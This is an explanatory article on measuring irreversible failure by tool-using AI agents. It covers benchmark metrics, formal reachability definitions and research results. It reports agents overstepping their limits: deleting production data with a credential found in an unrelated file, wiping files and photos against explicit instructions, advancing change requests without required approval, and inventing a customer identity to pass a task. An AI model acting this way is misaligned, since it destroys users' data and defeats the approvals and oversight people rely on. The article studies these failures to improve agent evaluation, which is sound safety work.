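# Irreversible failure as a safety metric for tool-using AI agents

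## Tool-using agents and mistakes that cannot be undone

Irreversible failure is a safety metric for AI agents, programs that can work on people's files, databases and mailboxes. It measures how often an agent makes a mistake that it cannot repair. Most published scores for agents measure how often they finish their tasks. These measures can differ because an agent can fail a task harmlessly or finish it while destroying something else.

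### How an agent acts

An agent combines a large language model with a set of tools. On its own, the model can only produce text in reply to text. The tools are functions that do things such as search a customer database or run a command on a computer. The model receives a text description of each tool, and to use one it writes the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software reads that request, runs the function and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next step, which may be another call, a message to a user or a final answer. This loop continues until the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

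A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The environment is everything outside the model that the tool calls can reach. The environment state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, such as the rows in a database, the files on a disk, the messages already sent and the balance of an account.

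*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known tests of agents, uses customer service tasks. It gives an agent a company's database tools and a written policy to follow, and has a second language model play the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the airline tasks as involving bookings, cancellations, seat upgrades, loyalty programmes and changes of itinerary, and the retail tasks as involving orders, returns, exchanges and account details. Suppose the customer wants to cancel a flight. The agent asks for the booking number, looks up the reservation, compares the fare with the policy and cancels. Unlike the lookup, the cancellation changes the database. A call that changes something outside the agent is called a mutating call.

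Let $s_t$ be the environment state before step $t$ and $a_t$ the agent's call at that step. The environment returns a result $o_t$ and moves to state $s_{t+1}$. A read-only call leaves the state unchanged, so $s_{t+1}=s_t$, while a mutating call changes it. The trajectory contains the calls and results but not the states, so a call that returns only "success" may have changed much more than the model, or a person reading the log, could tell from the reply.

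### How evaluators score agents

The usual score depends on how a run ends. τ-bench compares the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state specified for that task. Programming benchmarks typically run automated tests on the finished code. Each run passes or fails, and the task success rate is the share of runs that pass.

Agents vary from one attempt to the next, even at the same task, so evaluators often run each task several times. Two numbers then describe the outcome. The first, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them pass, the estimate for that task is $c/n$, and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced the other number, pass^k, which is the chance that all of $k$ attempts at the same task succeed. Its estimate for one task is

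$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts, drawn from the $n$, that contain nothing but passes. With six passes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 0.75, pass^2 is 15/28 or about 0.54, pass^4 is about 0.21, and pass^8 is zero. (An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It rises with $k$ where pass^k falls. It suits work where somebody can inspect several attempts and keep the best one, which is little comfort to a passenger whose flight the agent has just cancelled.)

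Pass^k adds information about consistency. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each task has a pass@1 of 0.75, and so does an agent that always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest. But pass^8 is about 0.10 for the first agent and 0.75 for the second. When Yao and colleagues ran the benchmark in 2024, GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, passed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail domain was below 25%. Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark to study reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses it partly because errors can accumulate over its long dialogues.

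Neither number distinguishes between kinds of failure. An agent that gives up and an agent that cancels the wrong person's flight both score zero for the run. Both numbers also rely on the evaluator restoring the database to its starting state before each attempt, so damage from one attempt doesn't carry over to the next. People who use agents on live systems have to arrange their own way to undo damage, and in 2026 several of them found out how well theirs worked.

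### Three incidents from 2026

The best documented case involves PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 24 April. A little over thirty hours later, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try things out. It ran into a credential mismatch and, although nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

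To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, unaware that it could also be used to delete any volume. The agent deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send it commands. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live production database along with its backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself.

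When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane's title calls this a "confession", but a model's account of why it did something is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. Crane's account of how the deletion happened is better supported because Railway, the other party, confirms it. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog also describes a long-lived token stored on disk and an API call that ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it.

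Within ten minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, who replied that this should not be possible and added, "We have evals for this." Thirty hours later, the company still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers were already arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April, three days after the deletion, and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data. The data may have come from the off-site backups Railway keeps in case of events such as a datacenter failure.

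The September case ended worse, though there is less evidence for it. A developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to *«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies on which the agent tested its fixes.

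Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to other locations on the disk. These pointed to the developer's live files. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files they pointed to. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and, by the developer's calculation, the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The deletion took 103 seconds, a rate of more than 500 files a second. The script had finished before the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

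Programmers can normally recover deleted files with Git, a program that stores earlier versions of a project's files, but the script had also deleted files in Git's storage folder. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but their contents were gone, and the developer admitted to having no current copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. Readers on Reddit suggested file-recovery software and Windows shadow copies, but no recovery has been reported. All of this rests on one developer's post, since deleted, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes, and Antipov points out that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. If the account is right, the agent still had a 91% success rate over the eleven jobs.

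In the remaining case, early in the year, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories*, a series by a company that sells software for isolating programs, reports that he had given permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder holding fifteen years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. It used terminal commands, which bypass the Trash folder. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, standard recovery tools found nothing, and Davidov got the photographs back only with help from Apple Support, through a feature of iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage.

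### Undone by whom, with what, and by when

At the moment of deletion, these three cases looked much the same. In each, a mutating call had removed something valuable, and the user had no obvious way to get it back. The outcomes differed for reasons that had little to do with the agents. Apple's servers still held the photographs, and Railway turned out to be able to recover the database, but no one has reported having another copy of the 48,218 files.

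Whether the PocketOS deletion was reversible therefore depends on who is trying to reverse it. The agent could not, because the API it had used offered no undo. Crane could recover part of the data with an old backup and a weekend of manual work. Railway could recover all of it, given three days, but customers could not have counted on this. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had lost a volume to the same API call and asked for any snapshot from Railway's own infrastructure. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee answered that the call performs "an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period."

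Recovery depends on the means available as much as on the person. A backup restores data only as it was when the backup was made, so PocketOS lost three months of reservations until Railway stepped in. Sometimes a backup restores even less. In July, an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's production database after mistaking it for a test one, and the backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

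Whether a mistake can be undone also depends on how soon someone notices it. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their storage by hand, already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. After the incident, the company extended this to the API, which it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The request that destroyed PocketOS's database in April could now be undone within that period. An agent that noticed its mistake a minute later could reverse it, and so could a founder who heard about it the next morning, but a founder who found out after a long weekend could not.

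An evaluator has to decide what counts as irreversible before counting failures. An irreversible failure can be defined as one that no later action available in the same run can repair. This is more practical than asking whether a provider's engineers could reverse the damage, because the evaluator knows which tools the agent had and when the run ended, whereas a rescue depends on backups, goodwill and luck that no test environment contains. Under this definition, the PocketOS deletion still counts as irreversible, although the data was recovered.

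## Defining irreversible failure

An irreversible failure can be either irreversible damage, in which the agent has made an unwanted change to the world that it cannot undo, or a lost task, in which the agent can no longer reach the goal the user set. Evaluators need a separate test for each, since either can happen without the other.

### Damage and lost tasks

An agent can fail irreversibly by causing harm it can't undo or by making its task impossible to complete. If an agent emails an invoice to a customer and mistakenly copies in one of the customer's competitors, it completes the task but can't undo the disclosure of the prices. If an agent asked to buy two concert tickets spends so long comparing seating plans that the concert sells out, it can no longer complete the task, even though it has only read web pages and damaged nothing. An agent does both if it cancels a passenger's seat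 on a full flight when it should have changed the passenger's meal.

In tests, too, an agent can cause harm and still succeed at its task. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran agents on simulated business databases and compared each database before and after the run. In one task, agents made unauthorized changes to records in 20 runs across three models. The benchmark's own check scored 18 of those runs as successes.

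An agent can also end up close to its goal with no way of getting there. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent crossing thin ice. The direct route takes 10 steps if the ice holds, but half the time the agent falls through and stays stuck until the run ends at step 50, perhaps only a few steps from the goal. The direct route averages 30 steps, so a 20-step detour is better.

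Damage done during a long task can cause the task to fail. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that an early irreversible action limits the corrections an agent can make later. They contrast this with a chatbot's wrong answer, which the user can read and discard.

### States an agent cannot leave

Researchers in reinforcement learning were working on both problems before language models could call tools. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward, and its rule for choosing them is called its policy. Learning takes many attempts, and the environment has to be reset to its starting state between them. A simulator can do this automatically, but a robot that has knocked an object out of its reach has to wait for a person. A state that the agent cannot leave is called an absorbing state.

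*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learned two policies together, one for doing the task and one for undoing it. Before each action, the program estimated the value of following the reset policy after that action, which in the simplest case is the probability of getting back to the start. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the agent dropped the action and reset instead. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task.

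Some manual resets remained, so the researchers also needed a rule for recognising when the agent was stuck. They called a state irreversible once the reset policy had failed a set number of times. They described this as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition, because a better policy might have escaped.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) addresses a different concern, that an agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its path. To penalise such side effects without listing them all in advance, the paper measures which states the agent's actions have put out of reach. It defines reachability by the best possible policy rather than the one the agent has learned, so the measure is a property of the environment. A definition of irreversible failure for tool-using agents can reuse most of this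 measure.

### A formal definition

Let $Y$ be a set of environment states that somebody would like to reach. Let $N_\pi(s;Y)$ be the number of calls that an agent with policy $\pi$ makes, starting from state $s$, before the environment first enters $Y$. If the environment is already in $Y$, the number is zero. The reachability of $Y$ within $H$ calls is

$$R_H(s;Y)=\max_{\pi}\Pr\left[N_\pi(s;Y)\le H\right],$$

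where the maximum runs over every way of using the available tools and permissions. One version of Krakovna and colleagues' measure allows any number of steps. A run does not, so $H$ sets a limit. When the tools behave predictably, $R_H$ is 1 if some sequence of at most $H$ calls leads to $Y$, and 0 if none does.

Let $A$ be the set of acceptable states, $A_\varepsilon$ the states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an acceptable one, and $G$ the states that meet the goal. After the call at step $t$, the environment is in state $s_{t+1}$, and there is

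$$\text{irreversible damage if } R_H(s_{t+1};A_\varepsilon)=0,\qquad \text{a lost task if } R_H(s_{t+1};G)=0.$$

After the misdirected invoice, the environment is in $G$ but can never reach $A_\varepsilon$. After the concert sells out, it is in $A$ but can no longer reach $G$. An agent may also be able to reach either $A_\varepsilon$ or $G$ but not both at once, if repairing the damage requires undoing the task.

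The set of acceptable states $A$ must include more than the starting state, because many tasks require irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. $A$ therefore has to include the states that result from changes the task calls for.

Definitions of irreversible failure also have to allow for what other people do in the meantime. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a diner waits for a dish on a conveyor belt. They tried three penalties for departing from the starting state, and two of them led the agent to take the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

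*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found a similar problem with ordinary files. In its tests, an agent edited a document, and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved original recovered the starting state exactly, but it erased the other writer's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. The state the environment would have reached without the agent's mistake is therefore a better reference than the starting state. In a sealed test, where only the agent changes anything, this is the starting state plus any changes the task allows.

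Both tests give a yes or a no, so they ignore the amount of harm. Krakovna and colleagues raised this objection to earlier measures, under which breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred. Their remedy, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states. If $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the reference state and $S$ the set of all states, it equals

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\left(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\right).$$

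Here $R$ is reachability as before, with a single state as the target. Deleting thousands of files makes more states unreachable than deleting one, so it scores higher. But the exact calculation covers every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues call it intractable for anything more complex than a grid world. For a company's file server, an evaluator can keep the yes-or-no count and record the amount of damage as well.

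### Three meanings of "cannot repair"

The formal definition uses "cannot" in its strictest sense, meaning that no sequence of tool calls could make the repair, whoever chose them. Whether such a sequence exists depends on the tools and the state of the environment, not on the agent. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the same point about planning, that a better planner cannot unsend an email that has already arrived.

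A repair may instead be *improbable*, meaning that this particular agent would almost never find one. Write $V^\pi_H(s;Y)=\Pr[N_\pi(s;Y)\le H]$ for the agent's own chance of reaching $Y$. A repair is improbable if this chance is no greater than a small threshold $\delta$, such as 5%. Eysenbach and colleagues used a quantity of this kind to decide when their agent should turn back. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimate one for lost tasks, by restarting coding agents many times from points within a failed run. (A language model's next call depends on everything it has read so far, so they define the chance for the whole history of the run and not only for the environment state.)

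Finally, a repair may be merely *unobserved*, meaning that the agent did not make one in the recorded run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents, calls its unrecoverable errors "only empirically unrecoverable" because it does not claim that recovery was impossible.

Suppose a coding agent misdiagnoses a bug and spends the rest of its run on the wrong file. A repair is possible if the agent has enough steps left to revert its edits and start again. The repair is improbable if the agent almost never does this when an evaluator restarts it many times from that point. A single failed run shows only that the evaluator did not observe a repair.

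Real incidents can be hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during an experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin (Fortune, 2025). The agent told Lemkin that rolling the database back would not work, but he then recovered the data by hand. The deletion was therefore reversible for Lemkin, but it was reversible for the agent only if the agent could have started the recovery itself. One run cannot show how often it would have tried.

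Moving from impossible to improbable to unobserved repairs can only add to the count of irreversible failures, provided that the evaluator applies all three standards to the same unrepaired runs. No agent can do better than the best policy, so $V^\pi_H\le R_H$. Where a repair is impossible, the agent's chance is therefore zero, which is below any threshold. And every unrepaired run is one with no observed repair. (The proviso matters because an agent with a 5% chance of a repair will sometimes get lucky, and a run that it has repaired should not count under any standard.)

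Different definitions of irreversible failure can give very different counts. Suppose an agent does some harm in each of 100 runs. In 10 of them no repair exists, in 20 the agent has a 5% chance of finding one, and in 70 it has a 50% chance. On average, the agent leaves 10 + 19 + 35 = 64 runs unrepaired. Counting only the runs where repair is impossible gives 10 irreversible failures. Including the unrepaired runs where repair was improbable gives 29, and counting every unrepaired run gives 64.

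Impossibility of repair is the fairest standard for comparing agents, because the same deletion gets the same verdict whichever agent made it. It is also the hardest to establish, because a failed repair doesn't rule out another that works. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and tried several ways to recover it. When they opened the page afresh, an ordinary text box was empty. The browser's command for reopening a closed tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

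The improbability of repair matters more to someone about to deploy a particular agent, since a repair that the agent never finds is no use to them. But under this definition, a more capable agent can do the same harm and get a better score. Counting unobserved repairs requires only the finished run, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that never looked for a repair from one that had none to find.

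Damage is better defined as irreversible when repair is impossible, as long as the evaluator lists the repairs considered. Impossibility of recovery is often too strict a standard for lost tasks, especially in programming, where an agent with steps left can usually discard its work and start over. It is more informative to count a task as lost when recovery is improbable, which is the standard used to measure points of no return.

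### What an evaluator has to fix

An evaluator has to decide who may make the repair before applying even the strict standard. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the party responsible for the action can restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS's data failed the second condition because only Railway could restore all of it. An agent that has to email an administrator for a backup fails the same condition.

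"Available" tools should mean those the agent is permitted to use, which may be fewer than those it can access. An agent might find an administrator's password, much as the PocketOS agent found its token, and use it to restore a backup. Counting that as a repair would give the agent credit for a second breach. The verdict also applies only to the tools as they were at the time, before any changes like the one Railway later made to its API.

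The limit $H$ can be the number of calls left in the run or a fixed allowance after every step. The number left shrinks to zero by the end of the run, so any mess still there counts as irreversible, even a temporary file that one more call would have removed. For the same reason, a late failure to recover may reflect either a hopeless position or a shortage of steps. Shen and colleagues repeated some of their restarts with the full budget of steps to tell the two apart. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, excludes points of no return after step 420 of 520 from its main test of early warning. A fixed allowance avoids the problem of a shrinking limit, but it counts calls that the agent would not really have had.

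Elapsed time needs a separate limit, because some changes become permanent without any further tool call. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it stays intact until it reaches the end and breaks. Similarly, a deletion under Railway's 48-hour rule becomes permanent when the 48 hours run out.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for differences that remain after a repair. Waghmare and Sufi used a tool to create a table in SQLite, a small database program, and then deleted the table. If the table had numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained. With no tolerance, this would count as irreversible damage, which is unreasonable for most purposes. Undoing a Git commit that the tool had made halfway through a merge left a more important difference, because it restored the files but not the record of the unfinished merge. A single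 numerical tolerance would not separate these cases well, so an evaluator also has to list the parts of the environment that count. Waghmare and Sufi, for example, left out some of Git's timestamps.

Whether compensation counts as a repair also depends on the tolerance. Zhai and colleagues distinguish an exact inverse, a call that returns the world to its earlier state, from a compensating call, which only makes the result acceptable. Cancelling a mistaken booking for a fee is compensation, and so is sending a correction after a mistaken email. An evaluator can set a maximum acceptable fee. The correction is harder to accept as a repair, because the recipient has still read the original email.

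Zhai and colleagues list creating a file and deleting it as inverses of each other. Deleting a new file undoes its creation, but recreating a deleted file undoes the deletion only if a copy of the contents survives.

### One deletion and three backups

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 20 GB on a server. The agent deletes a 30 GB directory of research data and stops without noticing its mistake. The disk now has enough space, so the agent has not irreversibly failed the task. Whether it has caused irreversible damage depends on what backup exists and on the evaluator's choices. The table assumes that any backup is complete and up to date, and that the agent had enough calls left to restore it.

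| Backup | Could the agent have repaired it? | Did the agent repair it? | Could the agent or an administrator have repaired it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a folder the agent may use | Yes: reversible | No: irreversible | Yes: reversible |
| In storage that only an administrator may use | No: irreversible | No: irreversible | Yes: reversible |
| None | No: irreversible | No: irreversible | No: irreversible |

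The agent made the same mistake in all three cases, but the number of irreversible cases is two, three or one, depending on the column. The definition proposed here uses the column for what the agent could have repaired by itself. Under the improbability standard, the reachable backup would make the failure reversible only if the agent had a reasonable chance of looking for it. If this agent would look for it in 2% of attempts, all three cases are irreversible under a 5% threshold.

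Other details can change the verdict when the agent can reach the backup. If the backup dates from the previous night and a researcher added results in the morning, restoring it does not recover those results, and the evaluator has to decide whether that loss is tolerable. The restored directory also takes up 30 GB again. If the agent may delete other files, such as old temporary ones, it can restore the data and still free the space. Otherwise, it has to choose between restoring the research data and completing the task.

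### Bypassed approvals

Some harmful actions change only things that the tools could reset. In the task that produced Khurdi's 20 unauthorised runs, a user asked the agent to reopen an incident report and advance a change request, which is a record of a planned change to a company's computer systems. The change request needed approval from a Change Advisory Board, and the database contained none. The agent should have reopened the incident and left the change request alone.

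Khurdi separates damage that the tools cannot undo, such as a deletion or an outgoing message, from damage he calls governance-irreversible, such as advancing a request without authorization. The agent can set the changed field back to its old value, but this "does not restore an authorization that was never obtained".

Including such cases greatly increases the count. Khurdi's main results for the three models contain 42 damaging runs. In nine, the agent deleted a record with a tool that Khurdi's register lists as irreversible. In three more runs of the same task, it altered a record without deleting it. The other 30 are the 20 runs of the change-request task and 10 runs in which the agent reassigned support cases it should not have touched. Khurdi counts all 30 as governance-irreversible, although the register lists the tools used as reversible.

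There is a good argument for counting skipped approvals as irreversible failures, even when somebody can correct the record. The board might have refused the change or asked for a later date, and it loses that chance once the agent goes ahead. Other people may also act on the record before anyone corrects it. For example, an engineer who sees that a change request has moved forward may start work on the change. If the evaluator ignored every case in which somebody could reset a field, a company would get a misleadingly low figure for how often agents bypass its controls.

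However, every unauthorised act is irreversible in this sense. Nobody can change the fact that the agent did not ask first, whether it deleted a database or only opened a file it should have left closed. In the formal definition, the missing approval is part of the run's history, not the environment state. If an evaluator added the history to the state, no earlier state could return, and even a harmless lookup would be irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this problem by keeping reversibility separate from authorisation and severity.

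Khurdi's data give another reason for caution. In 18 of the 20 runs of the change-request task, the agent edited parts of the request such as the description, the implementation plan or the closing notes, but never changed its status. These edits were outside the task, but they are hard to call bypassed approvals, and anyone with the old text could put it back.

The reassigned support cases show a different weakness, this one in the register's labels. In one run, the agent reassigned 189 cases outside its task. The same tool can move them back, but only if somebody knows each case's previous group. If neither the agent nor the database kept that information, the damage is irreversible in the ordinary sense, and the evaluator can count it without any argument about approvals.

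It is better to report bypassed approvals as a separate number because they call for a different remedy than lost files do, though they may worry a company more. A backup would have protected the nine deleted records, but the only protection against an agent that acts without approval is to stop it before it acts.

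## Why task success does not measure irreversible failure

A task success rate measures how often an agent reaches its goal. An agent can succeed or fail at its task with or without causing irreversible damage, so a run can end in four ways. The table shows these for the earlier request to free 20 GB on a server.

| | No irreversible damage | Irreversible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | The agent deletes old temporary files and frees the space. | The agent deletes the only copy of some research data and frees the space. |
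| Task fails | The agent finds nothing it may delete and stops. | The agent deletes the only copy of some research data, but the disk is still too full. |

A success rate combines the two cells in each row. All lost tasks are in the bottom row, where they count the same as failures that a second attempt could fix.

Publishing a damage rate beside the success rate helps, but it doesn't fill in the table. If a share $S$ of runs succeed and a share $D$ do damage, the share that do both can lie anywhere between

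$$\max(0,\;S+D-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(S,\;D).$$

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs and causes damage in 5% may have caused all of that damage in successful runs, or none of it. The difference matters because a failed run gives the people relying on the agent a reason to check what it did, but damage from a successful run may go unnoticed until the backups needed to repair it have expired.

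### Damage in ordinary runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,518 recorded runs from standard tests of programming, command-line work and bioinformatics. These tests measure ability and are not designed to provoke unsafe actions. A keyword scan picked out commands that might be unsafe. A language model then read the whole run and recorded whether each action was necessary and reversible, how severe it was, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

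The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65 unsafe actions. It classified all of them as unnecessary and 75% as irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had acknowledged no risk. The most common were 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. The benchmark scored one run as solved even though the agent, after running out of disk space, had cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

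One judge found 3 solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action, and another found 14. The paper's other figures imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the estimated rate is between 0.3% and 1.2%, depending on the judge.

The keyword scan alone would have missed 77% of the 65 actions, so the judge evidently found most of them by reading the runs. Human annotators had labelled every step of the programming and command-line runs as correct or incorrect, and 54% of the unsafe actions were on steps they had marked correct. The annotators were looking for steps that led the agent away from a solution, and deleting somebody's experiment to free disk space doesn't do that.

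### Tasks chosen to provoke harm

To build *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to create tasks that an agent would complete while causing harm. They started with 200 harmless shell-scripting tasks, each with an automated test of the result. A language model slightly reworded a task, making the instructions vaguer or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a second test to detect a specific harm. An agent then attempted the reworded task without seeing either test. If it passed the task's own test and also triggered the harm test, the researchers kept the task. Otherwise, the language model used the attempt to revise the wording, up to five times in all. From the 1,046 tasks kept this way, the researchers selected the 150 that two language models rated highest for quality.

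One task asks the agent to append the contents of one file to another and renumber the lines. The reworded version adds that running the script again should not append the same content twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change.

Chen and colleagues then tested four stronger agents that had not been used to build the benchmark. The success columns below are from the paper, and the failure columns are calculated from its other results by subtraction.

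| Share of runs (%) | Succeeds, no harm | Succeeds, harm | Fails, no harm | Fails, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.7 | 72.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.1 | 56.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5-Pro | 35.6 | 53.7 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 44.7 | 50.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest success rate, 98.7%, but the smallest share of harmless successes. Across the four agents, about 96% of the runs that triggered a harm test also passed the task's own test, so an evaluator who examined only failed runs would have missed nearly all the harm.

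The benchmark contains only tasks on which a weaker agent had already done harm, so the overall rate of harmful success, 58.2%, is not an estimate of what agents do in ordinary work. Also, not every harm test is sound. Human reviewers examined 25 of the 150 tasks and judged 84% valid.

Many of the harms are also reversible. About half involve deleting, wiping or truncating something, but nearly a quarter involve loosening file permissions, which an agent can usually tighten again. Even the emptied file may be recoverable, since its text survives in the merged one. But each task tests for only one harm, so it would not detect other damage by the agent.

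### Broken rules and unauthorised changes

Other researchers have split the success rate according to whether the agent followed the rules. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, define a safe success rate and an unsafe one. Let $R_i$ be 1 if run $i$ passes its task check and 0 otherwise, and let $V_i$ be 1 if the agent breaks at least one safety rule during the run. Over $n$ runs,

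$$\text{safe success}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i(1-V_i),\qquad \text{unsafe success}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_iV_i.$$

The safe and unsafe success rates add up to the ordinary success rate. On τ-bench, a basic agent using GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, passed 22.7% of the airline runs and 21.2% of the retail runs, but none of the successes were safe. In one retail run, a customer was reluctant to give any identifying details. The agent made up the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, the test environment accepted them, and the agent passed the task.

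That would be a serious breach in a real shop, but it is not irreversible damage. Sah and colleagues count a violation when the agent changes something before verifying the customer's identity, carries out an irreversible transaction without the customer's confirmation, or invents an identifier. These violations belong in a separate count, as do Khurdi's bypassed approvals. The formula is therefore useful for irreversible failure only if $V_i$ records irreversible damage instead.

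The same caution applies to *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes for three larger models. Its count includes runs in which the agent misstated the company's policy to the customer. Leaks of private information are closer to irreversible damage. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports one set of tests in which a model scored 100% for correctness but 58.3% for safety.

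*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares every change an agent makes with a list of the changes the user authorised. It tests 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of successful runs.

The second figure needs a correction because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent ought to ask a question before doing anything. Those tasks have no goal to check, so the benchmark counts them as successes whatever the agent does. On the other 156 tasks, the models made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs. Not all of these changes are irreversible, but in 7.6% of all runs an unauthorised change was visible outside the user's organisation. A typical example is an email to a customer.

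Estimates of harm in successful runs therefore range from well under 1% to more than 70%. Most of that spread comes from the choice of tasks and from what each evaluator counts as harm, so the figures don't give a general rate. They do show that an agent can complete its task and still cause harm.

Success rates are also a poor guide to which agent does less harm. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

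In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of runtime risks for agents that work in a user's workspace, 97.4% of the 4,461 unsafe runs passed their completion check. By subtraction, about 86% of the safe runs did. This may be because an agent that stops when something looks wrong stays safe but leaves the job unfinished. If so, choosing agents by completion rate would favour those that don't stop.

### Why irreversible failures should weigh more

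When an agent fails without doing damage, the user loses some time and can run it again. Running it again can't undo an irreversible failure, which is the main argument for giving these failures more weight than others.

Suppose that every attempt at a task ends in one of three ways. With probability $s$ the agent succeeds and does no irreversible damage. With probability $q$ it fails irreversibly. Otherwise, with probability $r=1-s-q$, it fails in a way that leaves everything as it was, and the user notices and starts again. The chance that the task eventually ends in a clean success is

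$$s+rs+r^2s+\dots=\frac{s}{1-r}=\frac{s}{s+q}.$$

The failures that the user can retry have dropped out of the result. Only the ratio of $s$ to $q$ matters.

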